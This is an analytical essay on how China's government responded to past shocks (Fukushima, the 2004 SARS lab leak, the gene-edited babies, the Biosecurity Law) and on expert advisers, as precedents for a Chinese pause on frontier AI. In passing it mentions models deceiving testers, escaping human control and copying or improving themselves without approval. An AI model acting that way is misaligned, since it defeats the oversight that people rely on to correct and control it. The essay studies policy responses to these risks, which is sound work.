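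## Halts and laws after other shocks: Fukushima, gene-edited babies and biosecurity

China's leaders closed Wuhan because people there were dying. A warning about AI could come before anyone in China is harmed, so closer precedents may be shocks that revealed a danger but killed few or no people in the country. These include the infections that spread from a Beijing virus laboratory in 2004, the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 and the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018. The Biosecurity Law of 2020 followed the much deadlier COVID-19, but the law regulates research whose worst dangers, like those of AI, are still hypothetical.

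### A freeze in five days

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. China was then building more reactors than any other country. Its official target for 2020 was 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, nearly four times what it had. *Nuclear Crisis in Japan* (Tu 2011) reported talk of raising the target to between 70 and 86 gigawatts.

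At first, on March 12, the government declared that the accident would not change its nuclear plans (Xu and Wakabayashi, 2021, *Study on Public Awareness of Utilizing Nuclear Power in China*). But after more explosions at the plant, the State Council, chaired by Premier Wen Jiabao, suspended approvals of new nuclear plants on March 16, including preparatory work, until the country had revised its safety standards. It also ordered checks at existing plants and assured the public that every working reactor in China was safe, according to Xinhua's *China freezes nuke plants approvals* (2011). As with Henan's plasma stations, the government stopped an activity without admitting past mistakes, though this time it announced the halt and gave a reason.

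This was a level 4 response, and it came five days after the accident. But reactors kept running, and builders kept working on the 25 units that already had approval, according to World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy*. Companies with half-built reactors, which would have lost most from a complete stop, could carry on.

Specialists in nuclear safety, earthquakes and oceans then spent nine months examining 41 reactors in operation or under construction, as China Daily (2012) reported. They concluded the power plants met Chinese and international standards. But a few plants fell short of new requirements for flood protection, some research reactors were too vulnerable to earthquakes, and some operators had no procedures for a severe accident. The regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration, ordered improvements in eight areas. For example, plants needed mobile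 generators that could run for at least 72 hours with refuelling.

In February 2012 the State Council considered the inspection report and a draft safety plan, and sent both back. Zhou (2012), in *China responds to Fukushima*, calls this surprising, because ministries usually settle their disputes before a document reaches the State Council. It accepted revised versions on May 31, nearly 15 months after the accident. For new reactors, the plan set limits of fewer than one case of core damage per 100,000 years of reactor operation and fewer than one large release of radiation per million years. At the core damage limit, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one case every 1,000 years on average.

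On October 24, 2012, 19 months after the freeze began, the government announced that it would resume approvals. *China to resume construction of nuclear plants* (Lan, 2012) reported that the government would allow only a small number of projects by 2015, all on the coast. New reactors also had to meet the safety standards of the latest, third-generation designs. Before the accident, Chinese companies had been planning more than 50 reactors of an older type.

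Under this freeze, nuclear approvals could resume once the new standards were ready, whereas zero-COVID had no set condition for ending. A freeze on AI would be easier to lift safely if it also had such a condition. But the condition would be harder to set for AI, because engineers can estimate how often a reactor core will fail, and nobody has a comparable method for estimating how often a frontier model would escape human control.

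Legislation took far longer. Parliament's standing committee passed the Nuclear Safety Law on September 1, 2017, almost six and a half years after the accident. The law gave the regulator more powers, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Companies that build nuclear facilities without permission can now be fined up to 5 million yuan, and those that ignore the regulator's warnings can be shut down (Cao, 2017, *Nuclear agencies could face big fines*).

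### Why the leaders believed a foreign accident

Chinese officials had evidence of the Fukushima accident that did not depend on Japan's account. The explosions were shown on television, and on March 12 China's nuclear regulator began measuring radiation across the country and publishing the results every day. The accident also pointed to weaknesses that inspectors could look for in China's own plants, which stood on the coast, where a tsunami might reach them, and mostly used second-generation designs.

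It also mattered that no one stood to gain by convincing China of the danger. Japan was the victim of the accident and was not asking China to stop building reactors, so Chinese analysts had no reason for the kind of suspicion that later met Anthropic's call for a pause.

Public fear is a weaker explanation for the freeze. People across China rushed to buy iodised salt in the hope that it would protect them from radiation, but the rush peaked on about March 17 and the State Council decided on the freeze on March 16, so the rush can hardly have caused the decision. Public fear may have helped to keep the freeze in place. In online surveys by Xu and Wakabayashi, support for the government's nuclear policy fell from 58% in mid-2010 to 42% in May 2011. The size of the drop is uncertain, because people chose whether to take part and the later survey had only 721 respondents, all aged 20 to 59.

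The Belfer Center's *China’s Nuclear Energy Industry, One Year After Fukushima* describes China as the only major nuclear state to suspend approvals of new plants after the accident. China's leaders had a regulator that could inspect every site, and they could suspend approvals in a single cabinet meeting. They could also learn from the accident without blaming anyone in China for it, which may be the main reason they acted so much faster than they had over SARS.

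### What the freeze cost

By 2020 China had 51 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, short of the 70 that planners had discussed in the late 2000s, according to Sixth Tone's *How Nuclear Power Can Rebalance China’s Energy Mix* (2022). Chinese reactors run for more than 7,000 hours a year, so the missing 19 gigawatts would have generated at least 133 billion kilowatt-hours annually, over a quarter of what all the country's reactors produced in 2025. Coal plants made up much of the shortfall.

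Fukushima was only partly responsible for this. The requirement for third-generation designs made China depend on American and French reactors, which ran late and over budget. The trade war with the United States then put their suppliers in doubt. Developers waited for a Chinese design, the Hualong One, which began commercial operation only in January 2021. In the China Youth Daily article *Nuclear Power Takes Big Strides*, Jia (2026) puts more weight on the accident, which slowed and at times stopped approvals until 2019.

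The freeze lasted 19 months, but the programme took more than a decade to return to its earlier pace. In 2010, before the accident, work began on ten reactors. The government approved four reactors in 2019, ten in 2022, and at least ten in every full year since. World Nuclear News' *China approves construction of eight more reactors* (2026) reports the latest batch, which the State Council approved on July 31.

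The ban on inland nuclear plants left three sites in Hunan, Hubei and Jiangxi idle. By 2012, according to NS Energy, investors had put about 4 billion yuan into the Taohuajiang plant in Hunan, which was costing 200 million yuan a year in interest, and almost 3.4 billion into the Dafan plant in Hubei. The provinces lobbied for years to restart work, but in March 2016 the head of the national energy agency said there was no timetable for it, and the sites were still idle at the end of 2022.

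Beijing could resist this lobbying partly because it did not badly need the electricity. Nuclear power supplied only 1.8% of China's electricity in 2012. The country's energy consumption had grown by about 8% a year since 2000, but it grew by only 2.2% in 2014 and 0.5% in 2015. The freeze also served an industrial goal, because the three big state nuclear companies were, by Zhou's account, racing to produce their own third-generation designs. A government can hold back a technology much more easily when the technology has a substitute and the delay helps domestic firms catch up.

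### The gene-edited babies

On November 26, 2018, He Jiankui, a researcher at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, told the Associated Press that his team had helped produce the world's first gene-edited babies. They were twin girls whose father had HIV, and the team had altered the embryos' DNA to try to make the children resistant to the virus. A third gene-edited baby was born later.

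He Jiankui announced the experiment himself, so no whistleblower was needed to expose it. More than 300 scientists signed a statement condemning it, and the organisers of an international summit on gene editing criticised its design and ethics. On November 29, three days after the announcement, the Ministry of Science and Technology sanctioned those involved. He's university dismissed him in January 2019. Sixth Tone's *Can China’s New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?* describes these events.

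China already had rules against what the team did. Guidelines from 2003 banned implanting genetically modified embryos in a person, and the health ministry's standards for fertility treatment banned genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction. But *On Gene Edited Babies* (Library of Congress, 2018) found that the guidelines contained no penalties and that the fertility rules set a maximum fine of 30,000 yuan, then about $4,300. Supervision was also weak. The team forged a certificate of ethical review, and experts later questioned why a local hospital should be able to approve such an experiment.

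On December 30, 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, a hundred times that maximum. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. All three pleaded guilty, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). The charge was illegal medical practice, because no law made it a crime to edit an embryo's genes. Many lawyers thought the court had stretched the offence, which prosecutors had mostly used against dangerous medical procedures. The case is relevant to AI because, according to Sixth Tone's commentary, the offence required "serious consequences", yet the risks to the children were still largely theoretical.

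The Chinese state can act within days against a harm that has not yet occurred, as it did over the gene-edited babies. But it was acting against only a few people, and embarrassment abroad gave it a reason to act besides the risk. The penalties did not threaten the gene-editing industry, and scientists could still edit embryos for research within the existing limits.

Legislation took longer. In April 2019 legislators discussed a clause on gene research in the draft civil code, which the government had been revising since 2002. Technology Networks' *China Set to Tighten Regulations on the Application of Gene Editing* calls the clause a last-minute addition in response to the scandal. Some legislators preferred a separate law to a clause in the code, Caixin Global (2019) reported. The government also created a national committee to guide and supervise bioethics, according to The Hastings Center's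 *From Gene-Edited Embryos to Covid*.

The most important change came 25 months after the announcement. On December 26, 2020, legislators made it a crime to implant gene-edited or cloned embryos, with a sentence of up to seven years. The scandal may not have been the only cause, because NPC Observer's *Criminal Law Amendment (XI) of the People’s Republic of China* lists the amendment in the special plan for public health laws that parliament drew up during the pandemic. The amendment had its first reading in June 2020.

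The same amendment penalised misuse of human genetic resources, meaning samples such as blood and tissue, and the genetic data from them. The State Council had regulated these in 2019, but the law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out that the regulations referred serious violations to the criminal law, which then contained no matching offence. Much of this part of the law concerns foreigners. They may not collect genetic resources in China without approval, and anyone who illegally sends such material abroad can go to prison, the South China Morning Post reported. Legislators thus combined a response to reckless Chinese research with protection of Chinese data from other countries. They could easily do the same with AI, and a law prompted by a safety scare might end up mostly about secrecy.

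### When SARS escaped from the laboratory

In spring 2004, after the SARS epidemic had ended, two researchers at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing caught the virus in separate incidents. One of them, a postgraduate student, infected her mother, who died, and a nurse. Nine people fell ill in all. Investigators traced the infections to virus that staff had not properly inactivated.

Almost a month passed between the student's first symptoms and the health ministry's announcement in late April. The authorities then closed the institute and put hundreds of people in quarantine. The director of China CDC, the institute's parent body, lost his post that summer. In November, less than seven months after the announcement, the State Council issued binding regulations for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes.

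The regulations divided pathogens into four classes and laboratories into four safety levels. A laboratory needed official approval to work with the most dangerous pathogens, and only laboratories at the two highest safety levels could qualify. This is a natural template for AI, since a regulator could let any company train a small model but allow only companies with strong security to train the most capable ones. But approving a laboratory's equipment does not guarantee that people will follow its procedures. The Beijing institute was a leading national laboratory with the right facilities, and its staff had still taken insufficiently treated virus out of them.

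The rules came quickly because the victims had fallen ill in the capital, a year after the health minister lost his job over SARS. The source was also a state institute that the health ministry already supervised, and few laboratories had to change what they did. By contrast, the general Emergency Response Law covers natural disasters and accidents as well as epidemics and affects every ministry and province, and parliament did not pass it until 2007.

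### The Biosecurity Law

China had begun work on a wider biosecurity law before COVID-19. Parliament's standing committee included it in its 2019 plan and examined a first draft that October. But the law had low priority. NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* lists it in Category III of the five-year plan, which is for projects that need more study before anyone commits to passing them.

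On February 14, 2020, three weeks after Wuhan locked down, Xi called for biosecurity to become part of the national security system and for faster work on a biosecurity law. The special plan for public health laws then put the law in Category I, the top group. Legislators adopted it on October 17, eight months after Xi's call, and it took effect on April 15, 2021, China's National Security Education Day.

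Qin Tianbao, a law professor at Wuhan University, told CGTN (2021) that the pandemic sped up adoption of the biosecurity law, but that the law also covers biotechnology, genetic resources, bioterrorism and biological weapons. *China passes first biosafety law following COVID-19 epidemic* (Wan, 2020) cites analysts who linked the law to that year's arguments over how laboratories were run and confusion over which authority was responsible for what. Without the pandemic, China would most likely still have passed some biosecurity law, but years later and with less attention from top leaders. Because a draft already existed, China could pass the law within eight months of Xi's call for it.

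The law has 88 articles and creates 11 systems for preventing and controlling risk (Haynes 2021, *China’s New Biosecurity Law Gives Limited Insight into Government Priorities*). Four parts matter most here.

The Party's national security leadership makes the main decisions on biosecurity. According to China Justice Observer, a coordination body below it brings together the departments for health, agriculture, science and foreign affairs and the relevant parts of the military. This arrangement addresses a problem from SARS, when the health ministry lacked authority over the army.

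Under Articles 14 and 15 of the *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2020), the coordination body must also set up a national system for monitoring risks and issuing alerts. If monitoring suggests a danger, departments must investigate promptly and take measures to control it. Elsewhere, the law forbids anyone to conceal, falsify or delay a required disease report, or to tell others to do so.

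The law keeps the graded system for laboratories and bars low-level laboratories from doing experiments that require a higher level. It also sorts biotechnology projects into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations with legal status in China may carry out high-risk and medium-risk projects, and they must first obtain approval or register them. Government departments must keep evaluating a biotechnology after it comes into use.

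Finally, violators face fines, suspension of their work and, through the amended criminal law, prison.

It is hard to tell from outside whether officials enforce all this. China Daily reported that when the law took effect, ministries promised to build risk assessment and monitoring systems. Lawyers were still waiting for details on several points. Little public evidence has appeared since then. Reports of laboratories losing their approval or officials being punished for late warnings would be stronger evidence than the number of articles in the law. The Biosecurity Law clearly reaches level 3 on paper, but without such reports it is uncertain whether it amounts to decisive action.

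### Quick halts, slow laws

The table compares the four cases. The last two columns give the time since the accident or announcement, except for COVID-19, where they give the time since the closing of Wuhan.

| Shock | Who raised the alarm | What stood in the way | First strong measure | Lasting rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SARS laboratory infections, 2004 | Doctors and the health ministry | Slow recognition of the disease | Institute closed within days | Laboratory regulations in under 7 months |
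| Fukushima, 2011 | Japanese authorities and the world's media | Plans for rapid nuclear growth | Approvals frozen after 5 days | Safety plan in under 15 months; law in almost 6½ years |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | The researcher himself, then other scientists | A forged certificate; rules without penalties | Sanctions after 3 days | New criminal offence in 25 months |
| COVID-19 and the Biosecurity Law, 2020 | Doctors and laboratories | Secrecy and a narrow case definition | Wuhan closed | Law in almost 9 months, from an existing draft |

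In each case the state first used powers it already had and wrote new laws later. How quickly it wrote them depended more on how much work officials had already done and whether top leaders pushed for them than on how frightening the event had been.

A general Atomic Energy Law was already in the top category of the Chinese parliament's planned laws in the 1990s. After Fukushima, a draft went to the industry ministry. NPC Observer's *Atomic Energy Law of the People’s Republic of China* traces the law through one plan after another, several times only as a backup project, until legislators adopted it in September 2025. The accident did not speed up the law, presumably because the freeze and the safety plan had already dealt with the urgent problem. The planned AI legislation could also stay on such lists for years without meaning that the government was ignoring the danger. A better sign of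 how seriously it took a warning would be whether regulators stopped granting approvals.

China's government seems to have found it easier to act when everyone could see the event, there was a culprit, a regulator was already in place and restraint meant giving up little.

Every case had a visible event, but having a culprit was less important. Fukushima had no culprit in China, yet it led to the broadest halt. When there was a culprit, the response tended to focus on that person or institute, and the government could punish a few people and leave the wider activity alone. Having a regulator clearly sped up the response. The nuclear administration could stop approving plants at once, while the ministries that dealt with gene editing had only weak penalties until the criminal law changed.

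Restraint required fairly little sacrifice in all four cases, if we count the Biosecurity Law but not the pandemic controls, so we cannot tell from these cases whether the condition is necessary. The closing of Wuhan shows that the leaders will accept huge sacrifices when a danger is already killing people in China, but in none of these cases did they accept large ones before a danger had killed people there. All four cases also come from a list of shocks that did lead to action, so we cannot use them to estimate how often similar shocks led to nothing.

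### Would AI meet the conditions?

An AI test result would be much less visible than any of these events. Few people outside the field would understand a report that a model had deceived its testers, and there would be no patients or wrecked buildings to film. The response to He Jiankui's announcement shows that the government can act before harm has occurred, but that case involved real children and an act that scientists in China and abroad condemned almost unanimously. Experts disagree about what alarming AI tests mean. An AI disaster would be visible to the public, but investigators would have to show that AI had caused it.

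Officials could blame a Chinese AI company, although they would have more to lose by punishing it than by punishing a university researcher. If the company had released an open-weight model and someone else had altered it before the disaster, officials could blame that person and continue to allow open release. China might restrain its own developers even less if the culprit were foreign. If an American model caused a disaster, Chinese leaders could treat the disaster as proof of American recklessness, or the model as a weapon to defend against, and see no lesson for their own laboratories.

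The comparison with Fukushima is most useful here because China has an AI regulator, the CAC. It could stop accepting new registrations of public AI services within days, much as the State Council stopped approving reactors. Existing services would continue, which would limit disruption and avoid angering their users. Such an order is more plausible than a sudden shutdown of all AI, and it could come within a week or two of a serious disaster abroad.

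It would leave a large gap, however. In 2011, work continued on the 25 reactors that already had approval, which was tolerable because an unfinished reactor with no fuel cannot melt down. But a model can be dangerous while a company is still training it or using it internally, before there is any public service to register. To close the gap, the government would need something closer to the tiers of the Biosecurity Law, with approval required before the riskiest research starts. Officials already know how to write such a law, but they would have to decide which AI experiments count as high-risk, and companies can run those experiments in ordinary data centres.

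AI fits the last condition worst. Coal could replace the missing nuclear power, and no rival gained a military advantage because China built reactors later. Hardly anyone wanted to sell gene-edited babies. But China's leaders regard AI as a source of national growth and power, and believe they are behind the United States. China would lose less by stopping if the United States stopped too, because a joint pause would not leave China further behind. An AI disaster abroad might therefore influence Beijing most if it first led Washington to restrain US companies.

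## When expert advisers have changed policy

China's leaders would have to rely on scientists to judge a test result from an unreleased AI model, whereas anyone could see that something had gone wrong at Fukushima. Scientists have changed Chinese policy before. Zhong Nanshan helped to do so in January 2020, when people were already dying of COVID-19, and others have done so with only a forecast.

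Governments also consult experts to justify decisions they have already made, and afterwards this looks much like a case in which the advice changed policy. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask what the leaders intended before they received the advice, and whether they then did anything they would not otherwise have done.

### How advice travels

An eminent scientist can write to a leader directly, but needs someone to deliver the letter. Most advice now takes the form of internal reference reports. Melbourne Asia Review's *Does academic opinion matter?* explains that academics write short reports that describe a problem, suggest a solution and name who could act, and that the Party's General Office selects some for the leaders. The academics hope for a *pishi*, a leader's written comment that ministries treat as an instruction.

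Chinese universities submitted 8,878 advisory reports in 2012 and 44,874 in 2021, and Party committees adopted about half. The figures come from a database for the humanities and social sciences, and many of the committees were local, so the figures don't measure how often a computer scientist's advice reaches the Politburo.

The Party turned to academics because ministries slanted their reports and local committees hid their failures. But it then gave academics reasons to please leaders too. Some institutions pay up to 100,000 yuan for a report that earns a comment from a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, compared with average academic earnings of 117,000 to 140,000 yuan a year. Ye and Xue, in *Motivated to Be Policy Entrepreneurs*, also find that experts at government-funded institutes write internal reports largely because their organisations reward it. Since the General Office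 wants reports on subjects that leaders already care about, AI and growth is a safer choice of topic than loss of control. If Xi showed a personal interest in loss of control, though, reports on it would probably multiply within months.

Ministries also appoint advisory committees of scientists, and the government sometimes commissions a large assessment from several agencies and academies. These assessments take a long time, but agencies cannot easily dismiss one they helped write.

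Politburo study sessions, which Hu Jintao started in 2002, are the most visible channel for expert advice. An expert lectures for about 80 minutes, members ask questions for 30, and the general secretary usually concludes in ten, according to *CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2020), a briefing from Singapore's East Asian Institute. The format suggests that leaders come to learn, and Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026) lists gathering expert input among the aims. The newsletter ChinaTalk is more sceptical. In its account, party staff choose the lecturer and fit the lecture to Xi's priorities, which can take three months and three rehearsals. Xi has usually settled his view by then, and the session is a way to communicate it to everyone else.

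The two study sessions on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025, each came about two and a half years after the event that had made AI urgent. The first followed a program's victory over a Go champion, and the second followed the release of ChatGPT. A study session is therefore a poor sign of early alarm, though it can precede action. A 2019 session on blockchain supplied language for ministry guidelines in 2021, and a July 2023 session on military governance came a few months before a purge of nine generals.

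### The letter of March 1986

In the early 1980s the United States, Western Europe and Japan all announced large technology programmes. According to Kankanews, a Shanghai news site, some people in Beijing wanted to invest at once, while others wanted to build up the economy first and import technology later. In February 1986 the radio engineer Chen Fangyun visited Wang Daheng, an optics specialist. The two then wrote to Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, with the nuclear physicist Wang Ganchang and the spacecraft engineer Yang Jiachi.

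The letter, dated March 3, bypassed official channels. Wang Daheng's assistant, who was Deng's son-in-law, passed it on, according to the Beijing Institute of Technology (2023). On March 5, Deng wrote on it that the matter needed a quick decision. The State Council held seven meetings and consulted more than 200 experts. On November 18, 260 days after the letter, the leadership issued the 863 programme, named after the year and month of the proposal. It covered seven fields, including biotechnology, space and information technology.

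When officials asked Wang Ganchang what the work would cost, he hesitated for a long time and suggested 200 million yuan a year. The leaders approved 10 billion yuan in total, Xinmin Weekly (2019) reports. Spread over the 15 years they expected the work to take, that is more than three times the annual amount he had suggested.

Deng already believed that technology mattered, and had called science a productive force in 1978. Other scientists were also lobbying, including the rocket engineer Ren Xinmin, who had urged the government at a symposium in Hebei to plan a space station, according to China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei*. But officials were still arguing about whether to invest now or later, and the letter seems to have ended that argument. It did influence policy, though it affected the timing more than the direction. The accounts of it are Chinese and celebratory,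 and letters that Deng ignored would not have been commemorated in the same way.

In the 863 letter, the four scientists warned that a country that fell behind then might never recover, and they called for more technology. An adviser who tells Xi that China must not lose the AI race can make nearly the same argument, but one who wants to slow down frontier models has to ask for the opposite. The letter therefore mostly supports the forecast that China would accelerate.

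### Song Jian and the one-child policy

The one-child policy is the closest Chinese precedent for drastic action on a scientific forecast of catastrophe, and it did enormous harm.

Song Jian was a missile scientist trained in Moscow and a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) recounts that the state practically destroyed sociology and demography under Mao, while most defence scientists carried on working. So when the government wanted population forecasts in the late 1970s, Song had computers, political connections and few qualified critics. On a trip abroad he had come across *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study that predicted disaster if the world's population and economy kept growing. From 1979 he and his colleagues applied similar ideas to China, which had about a billion people. They claimed that its ideal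 population in 2080 was 700 million or less.

A population replaces itself at about 2.1 births per woman. At two births, each generation is about 95% as large as the one before, and at one birth, about 48%. Anyone who accepted the target of 700 million therefore had to accept something close to one child per family. The weak point was the target itself, which a computer could not help anyone check. Marketplace (2010) reports that Song's projections "wowed" the audience at key meetings.

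Scholars disagree about how much Song changed policy. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, in *Just One Child*, writes that a handful of aerospace engineers hijacked the making of population policy. White (2016), in *China's Population Policy in Historical Context*, agrees that the scientists persuaded Deng, and adds that their data were faulty. But Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, point out that the leaders were already considering a one-child limit in 1978, before Song's projections, and wanted faster growth in income per person. The state had also been forcing people to limit births since the early 1970s, and by the end of that decade fertility had fallen from almost six births per woman to fewer than three.

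The dates suggest that Whyte, Wang and Cai are right that Song did not give the leaders the idea of a one-child limit, but the dates don't show that the leaders would have adopted it without him. *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy* (Whyte, 2015) cites a study which found that a two-child limit combined with later marriage would have met the official target of 1.2 billion people in 2000. Song's work made that milder option look inadequate, which helped the leaders to dismiss it.

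The leadership responded in less than two years. In September 1980 it published an open letter telling Party members to support the policy. In 1983 alone, doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations, many of them on women who had not freely agreed. Yet fertility was higher in 1990 than in 1980. The government, which kept the policy for 35 years, later said it had prevented 400 million births. That estimate extends the slow decline in the birth rate from 1950 to 1970 in a straight line and assumes that nothing else would have lowered the rate further.

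So China's leaders can take extreme measures before any disaster has happened. In this case, however, families suffered and the leaders expected the economy to gain, whereas to halt frontier AI the state would have to give up something it wants. Judging by this episode, the most persuasive expert would be a trusted insider, probably from defence, with precise numbers and a single solution. That person could be wrong about AI, and could as easily recommend a crash programme as a halt. China has far more AI researchers now than it had demographers in 1979, so more experts would challenge a bad forecast, at least until Xi endorsed it.

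### How climate change became China's own problem

*How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) describes a more hopeful precedent. China's leaders long treated action on climate change as a foreign demand, but Chan argues that they now sincerely regard climate change as their own problem. He thinks they could come to see large-scale AI risks in the same way.

China was a founding member of the UN's climate science panel in 1988 but resisted binding cuts to its emissions. In the 1980s and 1990s its power stations could not generate enough electricity for its factories, and peak demand often exceeded supply by 10 to 20%. Some commentators called climate policy a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold China back, and others now describe American warnings about AI in similar terms.

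Chan places the turning point in the middle to late 2000s. Twelve government agencies spent four years studying what a warmer climate would do to China. Their report, published in 2006, found that worsening droughts and other changes already threatened the country's food supply and fragile ecosystems. In 2011 the leadership made clean technology a core part of its five-year plan, and public talk of a conspiracy stopped, possibly because of censorship. The Chinese assessment came 18 years after the UN panel was set up, and the plan followed five years later.

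Energy security could explain much of this without any concern for the climate. China imports more oil and gas than any other country, and electric cars and solar panels reduce that dependence. Chan accepts this but replies that energy security would not explain why China tries to move away from coal, which it has in abundance, or to cut emissions from steel and cement.

That answers the energy argument, but concern about air pollution would explain both efforts, because coal plants, steelworks and cement kilns also cause smog in cities. The timing doesn't help separate the two motives, because Beijing was already scoring cities on their blue-sky days in 2006, when the climate assessment came out.

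A limit on greenhouse gases themselves would be better evidence of concern for the climate. Gittings (2025) notes in *Existential Risk* that Xi promised in September 2025 to cut emissions by 7 to 10% by 2035. That is a modest promise from the largest emitter, and some of the cut would come from measures China wants for other reasons. Breakthrough Journal's *Six Things the Climate Movement Gets Wrong About China* adds that the country leads in carbon-intensive industries as well as in clean ones. The concern seems genuine, but it has produced strong policies mainly where they also meant cleaner air, fewer imports or new exports.

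The assessment did not make China more accommodating abroad either, at least at first. In 2007, the year after it appeared, Hu Jintao still said that developed countries should cut emissions first and that developing countries should give priority to development. Similarly, China's leaders could come to believe in catastrophic AI risk and still refuse an American proposal.

The AI equivalent of the 2006 report would be a Chinese study of the harm AI could do to Chinese hospitals, power grids and laboratories. Chan points out that officials could take cyberattacks or runaway systems seriously without believing that superintelligence is close. A study by Chinese agencies would also be harder to dismiss as a foreign manoeuvre. But climate policy gave China industries that dominate world markets. Restraint on frontier models offers no comparable reward, and officials are unlikely to have another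 23 years to act.

### The scientists who warn about AI

Several prominent Chinese scientists already speak publicly about catastrophic AI risk. The table draws on *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), ChinaTalk, and Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. Zeng Yi is not the virologist of the same name who tested the blood samples from Henan.

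| Adviser | Position | View of the danger | Documented access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andrew Yao | Leads Tsinghua University's College of AI; winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour | If people do nothing, "we are going to be eliminated" (2024) | A public letter of praise from Xi |
| Xue Lan | Heads a Tsinghua institute on AI governance | Co-wrote an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of control (2024) | Three lectures to the Politburo; advises the State Council |
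| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; directs Beijing's AI safety institute | Told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction (2023) | Sits on a national committee on AI governance |
| Zhou Bowen | Directs Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safety should advance as fast as capability | Runs a state-backed laboratory |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairs the Beijing Academy of AI | Signed a call for a six-month pause (2023) | Runs a state-backed laboratory |
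| Zheng Nanning | Professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University | AI is a double-edged sword, and technology has caused disasters before | Lectured to the Politburo on AI in April 2025 |

Some of these experts may be more sincere than others. Logogram suspects that some Chinese experts talk about safety partly to join a global class of far-sighted technologists. Still, most of the statements it collected were in Chinese and for Chinese audiences, so they were hardly meant to deceive foreigners. Yao has been especially consistent. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his warning in June 2025 that once models are clever enough "they will deceive people". The collection was compiled by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for international limits on AI.

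Advisers' views also shift. Huang Tiejun has not withdrawn his support for the pause, but in 2025 he said that the right response to a sharp spear is to build a stronger shield. His academy has produced little safety research, whereas Zhou Bowen's laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

The column on access is easy to overrate. Xi praised Yao for his scientific work, but that doesn't show whether he has heard Yao's warnings. Xue Lan has the best record of reaching top leaders, but his most recent lecture to the Politburo, in 2019, was on emergency management. That might help, since he could present an AI danger as the kind of emergency officials already know how to plan for.

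ChinaTalk describes it as encouraging that both scientists who have lectured the Politburo on AI have spoken about its risks. But Gao Wen lectured in 2018, three years before he published his paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence with Huang Tiejun and others, so the paper can't be why the Party chose him. Helen Toner of Georgetown University argued in DigiChina that the choice of Zheng, the other lecturer and a specialist in computer vision, suggested little interest in the newest kinds of AI.

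In January 2026, People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, printed a dialogue with Zeng Yi about why superintelligence had become a global concern. Other scientists can infer from its publication that the subject is safe to discuss, though it doesn't show that the Politburo agrees with Zeng.

### An institute for talking to foreigners

Many of these scientists know their Western counterparts through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that Yao helps convene. In October 2023, near Oxford, the participants agreed that the world needed coordinated action to stop uncontrolled frontier development from posing "unacceptable risks to humanity". In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice later that year, they called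 AI safety a global public good, an idea Xue Lan had already developed in a report. The signatories spoke only for themselves, and no government is required to follow their statements.

The meetings did help prepare for the creation of an institution, CnAISDA. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at a summit in November 2023 that China attended. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese scientists said they wanted one too. A month later the Party's Central Committee set the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then founded institutes, before CnAISDA debuted at a side event to the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its members include Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI and two research bodies under the industry ministry.

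CnAISDA can represent China at meetings with other countries' institutes and can advise the government. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. CnAISDA does not test models itself, though several of its members do. Its website was only in English, and its name puts "safety" before "development" for English readers but after it for Chinese readers.

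CnAISDA's founding proposals went further than its powers, and included warning thresholds for AI systems that might threaten humanity's existence and ways to stop dangerous models from spreading. The scientists had at least put the idea into a document presented as having government support. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who announced CnAISDA, said the government backed its creation, but outsiders do not know which agency did so or what it promised. Elmgren (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, still saw obstacles to turning the members' ambition into influence.

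### From ideas to rules

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls the debate among academics and other intellectuals the "world of ideas". In his account, a proposal often circulates there for years before an agency needs it. When leaders want a rule quickly, officials use the concepts already available, though the debate itself doesn't decide policy.

Sheehan is cautious about how far concern over catastrophe has spread. The Carnegie Endowment treats Gao's paper as an early sign that influential scientists were worried. But leaders had said for years that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable", and the context suggested that they meant national security and independence from foreign technology. A scientist warning of catastrophe can use the same words to mean something different.

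It is hard to tell whether Xi's language on AI comes from expert advisers. In 2021 the committee that Xue Lan chaired for the science ministry published ethical norms requiring that AI always remain under human control. In July 2026 Xi used nearly the same words in a speech in Shanghai that also warned of loss of control. The advisers' language may have taken five years to reach him, or his staff may have chosen an obvious phrase that also suits the Party's desire for control. In his closing remarks at the 2025 study session, Xi also borrowed the idea of a public good, but he applied it to the benefits of AI, whereas the scientists in Venice had applied it to AI safety.

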